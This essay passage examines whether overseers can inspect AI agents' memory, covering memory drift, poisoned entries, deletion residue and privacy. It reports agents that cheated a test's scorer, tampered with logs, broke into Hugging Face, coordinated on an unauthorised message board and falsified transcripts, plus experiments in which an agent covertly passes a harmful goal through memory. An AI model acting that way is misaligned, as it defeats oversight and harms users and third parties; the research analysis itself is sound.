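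### How a preference hardens

Memory drift occurs when an agent's stored memory, or the behaviour it drives, gradually departs from what is true or intended. Lam and colleagues distinguish three kinds. In semantic drift, the meaning of an entry changes as the agent repeatedly summarises it. In procedural drift, the agent repeats a poor method until it becomes standard, as the household agent may have done with its shortcut. In goal drift, biases accumulated in memory pull the agent away from its original instructions. For example, a shopping agent that has heard months of praise for bargains might buy whatever is cheapest, even though it was told to buy what the family needs.

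Lam and colleagues illustrate semantic drift with a user's taste in food:

| Stage | What the memory contains |
|---|---|
| The user's own words | I like mild spicy food |
| After a summary | Likes spicy food |
| After further summaries | Loves very spicy food |
| Result | The agent suggests wings made with ghost pepper, an extremely hot chilli |

The first summary omits one word, as summaries often do. A later summary, based on the shortened version, states the preference more strongly. By the end, the agent is acting on a preference that nobody expressed. The user can't tell from the suggestion alone whether the agent made a random mistake or now holds a false belief that will affect every meal it orders. The stored entry would show the false belief, and the original message would show where it came from.

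Lam and colleagues also propose a way to measure this. They turn the current memory, M, and an accurate record, K, into embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculate:

```
drift = 1 − similarity(E(M), E(K))
```

E stands for the embedding, and the similarity is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. If each summary adds an error of at most ε, the total error after T summaries is at most T × ε. If the system corrects the memory against the original log after every N summaries, the total is at most about N × ε, plus whatever the correction fails to fix. With a summary every night and ε = 0.01, the limit after 100 nights is 1.0 without corrections and about 0.07 with weekly ones.

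The calculation assumes that the corrections work, and Lam and colleagues report no experiments. Embeddings may also fail to distinguish the entries that matter most. "Ask before buying" and "don't ask before buying" share most of their words and could easily get similar embeddings, although the second removes a safeguard. I would trust a direct comparison with the original message more than the score.

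### Entries that someone planted

Drift can happen without an attacker, but an attacker can use the same features of memory. An agent may save material from a document or web page in which someone has planted a harmful instruction. The instruction then outlasts the session for the same reason that Ines's appointment does. Later the agent retrieves it as one of its own notes, without the surrounding page that might have raised doubts. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe this kind of memory as "silently authoritative".

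Checking each prompt tends to miss a harmful memory entry because the agent saves it in one session and the harm occurs in another. Nothing bad happens when the entry is saved, and when it takes effect, perhaps weeks later, the user's request is innocent, so a prompt filter has nothing to flag. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that there may be no detectable anomaly at either point. Chu also found that none of the benchmarks, or standard tests, in the survey covered threats that build up across sessions. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) begins to fill that gap. The models tested became substantially less safe as misleading memories accumulated, and fixed warnings in the prompt were not enough to prevent it.

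The agent can also write the harmful entry itself. Das and colleagues used prompts to give an agent a bad goal that it could not act on in its current session. A second agent, with ordinary instructions, later inherited its memory. In 58% of runs, the first agent wrote the goal down and the second carried it out. The figure was 18% when the prompt described the first agent's values without stating the goal. Without the misaligned prompt, it never happened. The experiment shows that a bad goal can pass from one agent to another through memory, but not that today's agents tend to have one.

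It also offers an unusually direct comparison between memory and visible behaviour. In the runs where the first agent passed on a stated goal and the second carried it out, the second agent's replies to the user did not reveal the action 53% of the time, but the first agent had always left a note in memory. An overseer with access to memory would therefore have had a note to examine even when the replies did not reveal the action.

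An overseer who can read a note may still fail to recognise it as a problem. When another model screened each note before storage, the goal was carried out in 27% of runs, down from 58%. The screening worked better on flagrantly harmful goals than on ones that resembled ordinary workplace policy.

### Judging actions instead

There is a case for leaving the memory closed and checking what the agent does instead. A stored entry's influence on the agent harms nobody until the agent acts on it. Actions are fewer than memories and usually less intimate. Checking actions also works whether a problem comes from a stored entry, a flaw in the model or a file that nobody thought to inspect.

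Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a system of this kind, in which the model may propose an action but separate software decides whether to allow it. Low-risk actions can go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones need a person's confirmation, and high-risk ones need independent verification. Das and colleagues also favour checks at the moment of action, because in their tests neither screening the memory nor removing it stopped every bad goal. But they want the check to consider why the agent is acting and whether its current task justifies the action. That will often be difficult to judge without seeing what the agent retrieved.

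Checking the household agent's actions is enough for much of what it does. If the payment service refuses any order that Ines or Rob has not confirmed, the shortcut can't spend their money, and nobody has to read about Walter to ensure that. This works because they can state the rule in advance, the order shows whether it has been confirmed, and the check comes before the payment.

Judging an agent by its actions alone works less well when the same action is sometimes acceptable and sometimes wrong. A quick check of a catalogue is sometimes the right choice, so a rule against quick checks would block good work along with bad. A reply about diabetes is fine if it describes the right patient. In these cases the overseer also has to judge the reason for the action.

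Blocking an action also leaves its cause in place. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines what to do after an agent with a poisoned memory has misbehaved. Its method removes each entry the agent retrieved, one at a time, and reruns the request. If removing an entry makes the result much less harmful, the method flags that entry as suspect. It also looks for entries that contradict their neighbours, combines the two scores and deletes the entries that score worst.

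With GPT-4o, this cut the attack's success rate from 70% to zero on question answering and from 83.3% to zero on longer reasoning tasks. Deleting the same number of entries at random left the rates at 74% and 87.3%. An overseer therefore can't fix the agent by deleting some entries at random. Wiping the whole memory would presumably work, but the household would also lose its appointments and grocery rules.

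The results come from one known type of attack on fairly old models, and the method works less well when planted entries make up a large share of the memory. Testing entries separately also requires many reruns, 20 for an agent that retrieved 20 entries. *DriftGuard* (2026) aims to measure the influence of retrieved entries while the agent is in use. Like MemAudit, it checks how an entry affects the agent, not just whether its text seems suspicious. This helps because a planted entry can look ordinary.

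After a serious incident, people also need to know what the agent was trying to do. The agents that tried to tamper with logs in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their messages showed that the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined, was an offshoot of a broader effort. According to Greenblatt, the agents found a way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it. An investigator who saw only the break-in might have concluded that they wanted to steal the answers.

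The agents left these messages on a shared system they had turned into an unauthorised message board, where later agents could read what earlier ones had left. It was not the kind of memory feature Ines and Rob use, but it served a similar purpose, and investigators needed its contents. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that took part in the investigation, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

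METR now wants independent investigators to get complete transcripts after such incidents and to be able to rerun the models in similar situations, according to the news site The Decoder. The request seems justified for an incident of this size, because a list of the agents' actions would not have shown what they were working towards. These agents were taking a test, so their transcripts probably contained few secrets about ordinary users. But if investigators were looking into a fault in thousands of household agents, the evidence would include private information about people like Ines and Walter.

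## Does reading the memory show what the agent has learned?

METR's investigators could read what the agents at OpenAI had written to each other. Ines would have less evidence of what a commercial assistant had learned about her. She could open a settings page or ask the assistant. OpenAI admits that ChatGPT's memory summary leaves things out but doesn't say how much.

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, measured the gap for five products: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. Outsiders can't see everything a company stores, so the team invented two personas whose details they already knew. The personas covered 83 personal attributes, such as a date of birth, a medical condition or a bankruptcy, with unusual values that a model would be unlikely to guess. They mentioned these details while chatting with each agent about everyday tasks, without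 asking it to remember anything.

The team then deleted the chats, so that only saved memory should have remained. To look for each attribute, they read the memory page, asked the agent in general what it remembered, and asked about the attribute directly. They counted an attribute as stored if it turned up in any of these three checks. The audit took about 3,800 sessions on free accounts in June and July 2026.

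The team reports percentages, which correspond to these numbers of attributes out of 83:

| Agent | On the memory page | Named when asked what it remembers | Revealed by direct questions | Stored (found in any of the three ways) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 | 49 |

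The gap of around 20% in the paper's abstract is the difference between what direct questions revealed and what the memory page showed, as a share of all 83 attributes. It averages 21.2 percentage points in the results, and 25.5 in a second round of conversations that encouraged the agents to save more. The figure could be misread as the share of stored attributes that the pages hide, which is much larger. The pages showed about 42% of the stored attributes (86 of 203, the totals of the first and last columns).

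An agent may also have stored attributes that its page doesn't show. ChatGPT's page lacked 50 of the 83 attributes, and ChatGPT had stored 34 of those. If Ines found nothing about her heart there, she would have little reason to think ChatGPT hadn't stored it. Claude's page lacked 62, of which Claude had stored 5. The team reports a gap of zero for Claude because the page and the direct questions each revealed 21 attributes. But all three methods together found 26, so Claude's page was incomplete too. Anthropic said at the end of August, after the audit, that the page shows exactly what Claude remembers.

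When asked in general terms what they had stored, Claude named only 5 of its 26 stored attributes, and ChatGPT named fewer than its own memory page listed. These omissions need not be deliberate, since a model asked for an overview will naturally pick a few highlights. But an overseer who treats the overview as a complete list can miss most of what the agent has stored.

These counts are inferences from the agents' answers. An agent may hold an attribute and decline to reveal it, which would make the true totals higher. Some answers may have come from deleted chats that a company had not finished erasing, which would make the totals for saved memory lower.

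Jarin and colleagues also tested whether remembered details could be sent outside the product. Gemini was the only one of the five products that would send emails by itself, so they had it email an outside address and counted any attribute that appeared in the email but not in the current conversation. The disclosure rate was 31.9%, and 59 of the 83 attributes leaked at least once, including a home address and a miscarriage. Identifiers, such as passport and card numbers, leaked much less often, at 10%. The team designed the requests to draw information out, so ordinary emails would presumably disclose far less. Gemini's memory page listed none of the attributes in either round of conversations, although in the email test the user could still have found them by rereading the old chats.

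### What the agents recalled after deletion

The team then deleted the saved memories as well, waited 48 hours and asked again. These are the shares of direct questions that the agents answered correctly after the first round of conversations:

| Agent | After deleting chats | After deleting chats and saved memories |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% |
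| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% |

Gemini did reveal some attributes in response to other kinds of questions, so all five agents leaked something after deletion. Google's documentation describes an option to delete Gemini's saved memories, but the team couldn't find it and deleted the account's activity instead.

The finding for ChatGPT looks solid because it still recalled a persona's ulcerative colitis and the approval of a work visa, which are hard to guess. The ranking of the agents is much less certain. After the second round of conversations, Copilot's rate was 1.9% and Gemini's was 7.9%, and swings of that size are a reason not to read much into results from two personas. Claude's 0.6% might reflect a few lucky guesses at attributes with few possible values, such as marital status. Testing accounts that had never received the information would have settled this,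 but the audit had none.

Two days may also be too short a wait. OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems, and says it may take up to 30 days to delete what ChatGPT has remembered from past chats after a user turns that feature off. Repeating the questions after a month would help distinguish slow deletion from failed deletion. The distinction matters less to Ines in the meantime, because the assistant can still mention her heart.

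*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that the commercial audit lacked. It uses two versions of an agent's memory for each invented secret. In the first, the secret was added, the records were summarised and the original record was then deleted. The second went through the same steps without the secret. When asked a single direct question, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, produced the deleted secret in about two thirds of cases with the first memory and in none with the second. The deletion had worked as designed, but the summary still contained the secret.

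When the team removed or rebuilt every summary made from the deleted record, the model no longer recovered anything. This required a complete record of each summary's sources. The source of the household agent's note that "Ines has a heart condition" is no longer recorded, so the same clean-up would miss it. The experiment was also simpler than real life, since the summaries copied their sources word for word and the model saw all the remaining memory at once.

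Real memory stores contain many such derived entries. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) examined mem0, a widely known memory system for agents, and found that in one test the model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Deleted rows can remain in unused parts of the database and in backups, and version 2.2.1 of mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table. An investigator with access to the raw files might therefore read memories that the user believes are gone and that no longer appear on the product's own memory page.

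### Secrets that no entry states

The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses "derivational residue" to mean leftovers that let someone reconstruct deleted information. A text search for the deleted words won't find these leftovers, and neither will a careful person who judges each entry separately.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, tested how much of this residue survives. They wrote 456 secrets into 15 long conversations, each covering one to three months of a person's life. Some messages stated a secret outright, while other, ordinary messages implied it only in combination. For instance, a contract names a firm, a filing names the firm's owner, and a note about dinner names the owner's spouse. In a check with one model, the model could not recover a secret from any single message of this second kind, but it could recover 96–99% of the secrets from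 the full set.

Their definition of successful forgetting is exact:

```
D ⊆ X   and   X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S
```

X is everything the system deletes, D is the set of messages that state the secret, and each S is a minimal combination of other messages that implies the secret. So the system has to delete every message in D and at least one message from each S. Suppose a taxi booking to the cardiology clinic reveals Ines's condition when combined with either a repeat pharmacy order or a cancelled run. Deleting the taxi booking breaks both combinations, but if the system deletes only the pharmacy order, the taxi booking and the cancelled run still reveal her condition.

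Each secret in MemCut had almost 16 such combinations, yet deleting three well-chosen messages was enough on average. The systems seldom found the right three. In the simplest design, which stores every message and searches by meaning, deleting the messages that openly stated the secrets cut the share the agent could recover through its own search from 91–95% to 57–60%. When the researchers gave the model the surviving evidence directly, it still recovered 96–99%. Deleting ten more messages, chosen by a model from twenty candidates, left 39–76% recoverable across the five designs tested. The search had often left the important messages out of the twenty.

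The researchers deliberately made these secrets hard to erase, so the percentages don't apply to an average household. But the problem affects inspection as much as deletion. A regulator checking an agent's memory for health data could read every entry and correctly report that none mentions an illness, yet the agent could still work out that Ines has one. The company filters that keep health topics out of memory have the same problem, because a taxi booking is not a health topic.

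### Memory that nobody can read as text

The discussion so far covers memory written in words, but developers have reasons to use latent memory, which stores information as numbers and can keep fine detail without filling the prompt with text. *Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval* (2026), which proposes its own memory design, describes latent memory as "largely opaque and difficult to interpret". Some systems attach a readable statement to the numbers, but *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) found that corrupted latent memory can determine the result a group of agents reaches while the accompanying statement still looks plausible.

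Tools that translate a model's internal numbers into text are improving. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that works on activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written explanation, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction, on the theory that they must capture much of the activation's content.

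Anthropic tried the tool on a model trained to have a hidden motive, which caused dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. The motive was in the weights, so there was no memory file to open. In such a test, an automated or human auditor succeeds by naming the single motive behind the habits. With the new tool and no access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time. With other interpretability tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time.

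That is a real gain, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The explanations can also be wrong. Anthropic found some that described phrases missing from the text the model had been reading, and it looks for recurring themes instead of trusting single statements. An overseer can easily check that kind of error against the text, but would have no original to check if the tool reported that an agent believed Ines had a heart condition. The tool also generates hundreds of tokens, or pieces of words, for every activation, so reading a long history from end to end would take too much compute. And because it translates what is active at a given moment, it would probably reveal little of the knowledge in the weights that the current task doesn't use.

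### Ordinary entries with harmful effects

Even an overseer with a complete plain-text record has to work out which entries matter, and their wording can be misleading. In an example from *DriftGuard*, an agent that books flights retrieves several entries before paying. One reads oddly and closely matches the request, but is harmless. Another looks like routine payment information, but causes the agent to send the user's credentials to an attacker while reporting a successful booking. Changing the routine-looking entry prevents the leak, while changing the odd one has no effect.

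The researchers therefore define an entry's effect by experiment. They return to the moment before the agent's next action, rewrite one entry to remove anything suspect, and let the agent continue with both versions. Then they answer four yes-or-no questions:

- Did the agent's next action change?
- Did a successful attack stop succeeding?
- Did a rule violation disappear?
- Did a failed task now succeed?

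They run each comparison three times and take the majority answer to each question. This is too slow to do before every purchase, so they train a small model to predict the four answers from the information available before the agent acts.

The researchers tested the trained model on entries retrieved by an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless entries, the model caught 55% to 73% of the harmful ones, depending on the test set. Claude Opus 5, given the same information and some worked examples, caught 40% to 56%. On the hardest set, about 4% of retrieved entries were harmful, so roughly four in five of DriftGuard's alarms would be false at that threshold.

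Whether a memory entry is harmful depends partly on context outside the entry. When the researchers hid what the agent had done so far in the task, leaving their model only the memories and the task description, its score for picking out harmful entries fell from 0.61 to 0.47 on one test set and from 0.24 to 0.14 on another, where 1 is perfect. The same line about payment can be useless in one task and dangerous in another, and an overseer who reads it in a list of stored memories doesn't see either task.

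Reading the text does help. On one set of tasks, three kinds of attack succeeded an average of 57% of the time without any defence. That average fell to 17% when another model inspected the retrieved entries first, and to 4% with DriftGuard. When Das and colleagues screened memory notes automatically, the carry-over of bad goals between sessions fell by about half.

DriftGuard changes one entry at a time during training, so its labels don't capture harm caused by several entries together. It may also do worse on attacks unlike those in its training data. Most of the household agent's risk doesn't come from an attack, since nobody planted the shortcut. "Repeat orders go through faster without the confirmation step" is a true observation about the pharmacy's website, and it becomes a problem only when the agent treats it as permission to skip that step.

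### Records outside the official store

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 shared notes on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. An overseer who checked only the memory stores OpenAI had set up would have missed everything on that board.

The later investigation didn't recover everything either. According to METR's report, the agents also used other, less important boards, and the investigators' data lacked a small fraction of the relevant communication. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had successfully falsified passages, though only on a small scale. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators had unusually good access and already knew that something had gone wrong. Routine inspectors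 would have less time and no particular reason to look beyond the usual files.

So an overseer can conclude much more from finding an entry than from finding none. If Rob finds the shortcut, he knows that the agent had it available, and a retrieval log would show whether the agent retrieved it for the order. An outside evaluator who finds no entry about skipping checks can vouch only for the files they examined, on the day they examined them. They can't rule out that the agent learned to skip checks in some other form or keeps the note somewhere else.

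Running the same purchases with and without the memory can help find the cause. If the agent skips the confirmation only when it has its memory, something in the memory is responsible, even if every entry looks harmless. If it skips the confirmation either way, clearing the memory won't solve the problem, and the evaluator should look at the agent's instructions, its other files and the model itself.

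## What do users and third parties lose if others can read it?

An evaluator who reads the household agent's whole memory to find the shortcut will also learn that Ines sees a cardiologist, that Walter has lost his job, and how to log in to the family's pharmacy account. None of this helps explain why the agent skipped a confirmation. The loss of privacy might still seem small, because a company that stores the memory usually also stores the chats it came from, which contain more detail.

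### Is memory more revealing than the messages behind it?

A stranger would have to read months of shopping lists and small talk to learn about Ines's health from her messages. The agent has already read them, and has stored facts from her calendar next to facts from the pharmacy in its memory.

An agent's memory also includes conclusions the agent has drawn about its user. *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions* (Frazier and Joseph, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that notices its user goes to the pub after long days of meetings and starts reserving a table, although the user is trying to drink less. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* gives the example of an agent that detects more impulsive spending when its user's calendar is overbooked. The user may never have written down either pattern, or even noticed it.

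*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had saved about 80 regular users, most of them in Europe or the United States. The participants obtained their histories from OpenAI under data protection law and donated them. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries, belonging to 65 of the 80 people.

For 96% of the entries, the researchers found no sign that the user had asked ChatGPT to remember anything. They searched the preceding message for words such as "remember" and "save". The search terms they list are in English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so the true share of unrequested entries may be somewhat lower.

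They also found personal data in 28% of entries, and especially sensitive kinds, such as health or religion, in 7%. The 28% figure probably reflects entries that name or closely describe someone. European law defines personal data more broadly, as any information about an identifiable person, which arguably covers nearly everything in a named account. GPT-4o labelled the entries, and it agreed with the human annotators only 74% of the time on these categories. Agreement was higher (93%) on psychological content, such as a fear of failure, which appeared in 52% of entries.

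Most memory entries were faithful to what people had written, but GPT-4o rated about 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. That mistake is harmless, but someone reading a similar guess about a user's health has no reason to doubt it.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied 7,051 memories from 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. For 95% of the memories, they found no request to save the information, even after searching in several languages and allowing for misspellings. Health information appeared in 41% of memories, compared with 21% of conversations, though much of it was mild, such as an age mentioned in a fitness question. The share they rated high-risk was 3.6% for both memories and conversations. Some memories made a passing complaint look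 like a lasting condition.

Both studies cover an older version of ChatGPT's memory and rely on people who were willing to give researchers their entire chat history. People with more to hide probably didn't volunteer, so other users' memories may well be more sensitive.

The equal shares of high-risk material suggest that memory isn't simply a more dangerous copy of the archive, and an experiment supports this. For *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented 288 cases in which harmless remarks combine to reveal a secret, as in *MemCut*. The clues might be the date of an appointment, the code used to book it, and a public directory that links the code to a counselling programme at a particular clinic. The agent then did an ordinary task that didn't require the secret, such as writing a packing list.

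The agent revealed the full secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases when it had up to five retrieved memories, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% when it had the complete history. These figures measure how often a fairly small model revealed the secret, not how often a determined reader could work it out. In five of the six systems, the memory store contained the service, the place and the date in over 99% of trials.

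A chat archive holds more than an agent's memory, but the memory takes far less effort to read. The effort of reading the archive protects people, because a reviewer with ten minutes per case won't reconstruct someone's medical history from two years of chat but could easily read it in a list of forty memory entries.

### Contextual integrity

Ines's doctor and pharmacist know about her heart condition, but she would object if her employer found out, even if nobody had stolen the information. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity explains why. People share information in settings that have their own norms about who may pass it on, to whom and on what terms, and a flow of information that breaks those norms violates privacy.

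On this view, asking whether an overseer may read "the memory" is too broad a question, because its entries come from different settings:

| Entry | Why it is in the memory | Readers who fit | Reading that would break the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The appointment | Ines has to get to the clinic | Ines, and Rob if they plan the week together | A provider's reviewer learns about her heart |
| The secret | Ines wanted to send Walter a card | Only Ines | Anyone else, perhaps even Rob |
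| The grocery rule | The shop has to know what to deliver | Ines, Rob, anyone checking an order | A court or regulator infers the family's religion |
| The login | The agent has to order medicine | Ines and Rob | An evaluator sees the password, not just that a login exists |
| The shortcut | The agent worked it out itself | Any overseer | Hardly any |
| The boiler job | Rob wants the boiler serviced | Rob, Ines, a court if they dispute the bill | The heating firm learns that Rob will pay up to €200 |

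Whether an overseer should read an entry depends as much on the overseer's purpose as on what the entry contains. Rob, as operator, has a good reason to look into an unconfirmed order, but not to read about Walter while he does it. If the operator were Ines's employer, even the time of her appointment could be sensitive. A provider's terms may allow its reviewers to read all six entries, but Ines told the agent about her appointment so that it could plan around it, and the terms don't change what she expected. An outside evaluator needs to see little beyond the shortcut. A court's long-established rules about relevance would cover a disputed purchase but exclude information about her heart. The regulator's position is awkward, because checking whether an agent holds health data it doesn't need involves looking for health data.

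The theory is weaker where norms haven't formed. Nobody has settled what a family may expect of a shared agent. If providers routinely read memories for long enough, people may come to expect it, but that wouldn't make it harmless.

### Can agents keep the settings apart?

An agent with a good memory has to judge for itself which facts are appropriate to share whenever it writes to someone. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests this with ten invented people, each with about 147 personal facts and 45 tasks, such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. GPT-5 labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task while playing three characters with different attitudes to privacy. The test uses only the labels on which all three agreed, so it covers fairly clear cases.

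They then measured the percentage of facts that each model revealed at least once where it shouldn't have, across five attempts at every task. This ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o revealed the fewest of the eight models but was also the least useful, since it shared only 44% of the facts its tasks required.

These figures are cumulative, not the share of someone's secrets that a typical message leaks. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts inappropriately after one task and 9.6% after 40. Repeating each task five times brought the figure to 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts each time. Someone who tries an agent once or twice could easily conclude that it is discreet. *Privacy Collapse* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, reports that extra training to make a model more helpful can make it more likely to reveal facts inappropriately, for example by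 mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

All of those models date from 2025 or earlier. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, in 265 invented workplace scenarios where several people share a system of agents. Every task could be solved without leaking anything. Even in the best combination of model and set-up, 79.6% of runs leaked something inappropriate, exposed a fact to the wrong colleague or missed a fact the task needed.

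The type of information made a large difference. In the set-up with a single shared agent, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on only 0.2% of personal facts that had nothing to do with the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to a fact that the task needed. By that measure, the agent would be unlikely to reveal Walter's secret while arranging a meeting for Ines. But it would need to tell a colleague that she is busy on Tuesday morning, and it might add that she is seeing a cardiologist.

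Giving the agents memory helped them finish their work, and they sent each other fewer messages that leaked information, but information leaked through the memory instead. Without memory, 14.9% to 28.0% of the facts that should have stayed hidden from a colleague reached that colleague's agents, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. With a mix of private and shared memory, the range was 35.6% to 50.0%.

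These tests concern what agents tell other people, but they also matter for inspection. An overseer who wants to see only the relevant entries may ask a model to choose them, and that model will have the same difficulty separating relevant facts from the private details attached to them.

### People who never agreed

Suppose Ines agrees to let an evaluator read everything. She can waive her own privacy but not Walter's, and he doesn't know the entry exists. To use his rights under the GDPR, he would have to guess that his neighbour's assistant had made a note about him. Even then, a company searching for him would find only "Walter next door".

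Ines chose to mention him, but an agent with access to her messages could have stored the same fact even if she hadn't. Even with end-to-end encryption, the recipient's device has to decrypt a message to display it, and an agent on that device may then be able to read it. As CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* (2026) points out, the sender has no way to know. Walter could use the most secure messaging app available and check all his privacy settings, and an agent on the recipient's device might still read his messages.

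Some of this happens by default. In July 2025, according to CircleID, Google gave Gemini access to WhatsApp on Android phones, and many users learned of it only from an email. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, warned in October 2026 that independent developers were losing any ability to offer privacy. She wants operating system makers to let apps refuse access to AI. That would help Walter more than a setting on Ines's phone, because he could choose an app that keeps agents out on both his phone and hers. It wouldn't help if Ines told her agent the news herself.

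Other people can also tell the agent things about Ines. Frazier and Joseph ask whether a spouse or colleague could add entries to someone's memory profile without that person's knowledge. For example, Rob could tell the shared agent that Ines is forgetful about money, and an overseer might mistake this for the agent's own observation.

If an overseer reads agents' memories of a million users, this affects far more than a million people, and most of them have no account through which to object. Asking users for consent is still worthwhile, but it can't justify the whole inspection.

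### The security loss

All of this would be true even if every overseer were honest and careful. Giving overseers access also creates a separate security risk, even if none of them ever opens the file. A store that overseers can read is worth breaking into, and the people with access to it may be bribed, tricked or curious.

A burglar who read the household agent's memory could learn that Ines will be out at 10:20 on Tuesday. A fraudster who phoned about the boiler and knew the date and the budget would sound convincing. Leaking the login would be worse, because a thief could use it to act in the account. Ines can change the password after a leak, but she can't make her medical history private again.

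Agents also pick up credentials as they work. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a settings file, read all the variables on the computer instead, and leaked working passwords. If an agent's records keep whatever it reads, anyone who inspects them after such an incident will see the passwords too. This risk is growing as people connect agents to their money. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have detected personal agents active inside customers' accounts.

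When an agent stores information from a calendar, a bank and a clinic in one place, a weakness in one connected service can expose what came from the others, as New America warns. The longer an entry exists, the more chances a thief has to steal it or a court has to demand it.

Developers can avoid part of the security loss by keeping passwords in a separate vault and recording in memory only that a pharmacy login exists and when the agent last used it. Evaluators would lose nothing they need for oversight. This doesn't work for the appointment, because the agent has to be able to read it.

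### Do people share less when they expect to be read?

If Ines knew that strangers might read the agent's memory, she might stop telling the agent about her health, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Her silence would be a loss in itself and could also be dangerous. Frazier and Joseph imagine a user who once told an agent to forget a peanut allergy for privacy and ends up in hospital after the agent orders lunch.

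There is little evidence that users share less when they expect others to read an agent's memory, and no study appears to have tested this directly. Zaman and Hoque, drawing on earlier research, say that many users assume what they disclose stays within one chat. If so, how much they share now is a poor guide to what they would share if they expected a reader. The nearest evidence comes from research on government surveillance. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney reported in 2016 that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in June 2013. But reading an encyclopedia is different from confiding in an assistant, and other events may have contributed to the fall.

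Letting others read the memory may not make people much more guarded, since they already confide in assistants whose published terms allow staff to read some chats. But few of them read the terms, and a well-publicised inspection scheme would be much harder to overlook. An experiment could test this by giving identical agents to several groups, telling some groups that an outside evaluator may read the memory, and comparing what people tell the agent over a few months.

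### Does auditing the agent mean auditing its user?

In an essay on agents and privacy, Leathern argues that as agents become more powerful, they get harder to check without spying on their users. A more powerful agent needs closer monitoring to make sure it still does what people want. If it handles someone's email, calendar, banking, health records and friendships, its auditors need access to all of those. They also need access to its memory and reasoning, which amount to a record of how the agent understands that person. Leathern calls this the "verification paradox" and describes the result as surveillance of a model of the user's inner life.

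The argument is persuasive about open-ended audits. An auditor who asks whether anything is wrong can't rule out any part of the memory in advance, especially since entries that look ordinary can cause harm. The argument is less persuasive when the auditor has a specific question. Finding out whether an agent may skip confirmations doesn't require knowing why Ines goes to the clinic. Leathern's essay also allows for checks on agents. It recommends narrow, temporary permissions, memory that stays on the user's device, and audit records that users can see. With narrower permissions, the agent collects less, so there is less for an auditor to see.

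The reply to Leathern is that an agent nobody checks also threatens privacy. In October 2026 a technology executive, Shane Mac, reported that an AI agent had posted his personal bank balances in his company's Slack chat system. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the post also showed what he was spending his money on. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) identifies the agent as Grok Bot and reports that the leak happened after agents shared one cloud computer. The leak involved no theft or government order. By the standards of contextual integrity, it was probably worse than a review by a stranger bound to confidentiality, because the information went to people he works with.

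The case supports checking agents, but it doesn't show that anyone needed to read his memory. If the shared computer was the cause, an overseer could have found the problem by checking which agents had access to which files, without seeing any balances. The benchmark results point to a kind of leak that is harder to detect, in which the agent is allowed to know a fact but misjudges whom to tell. To detect that in real use, a person or program has to see what the agent knew and compare it with what the agent sent.

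A leak like Mac's badly hurts one person at a time, while routine inspection takes a little privacy from every user and everyone they mention, even though most agents would never have leaked anything. Inspection is therefore easier to justify after an incident, or for agents with a known fault, than as a standing practice for everyone. But limiting it to those cases would miss faults that nobody discovers until an agent has already told the wrong person.

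## Why did key escrow fail in the 1990s?

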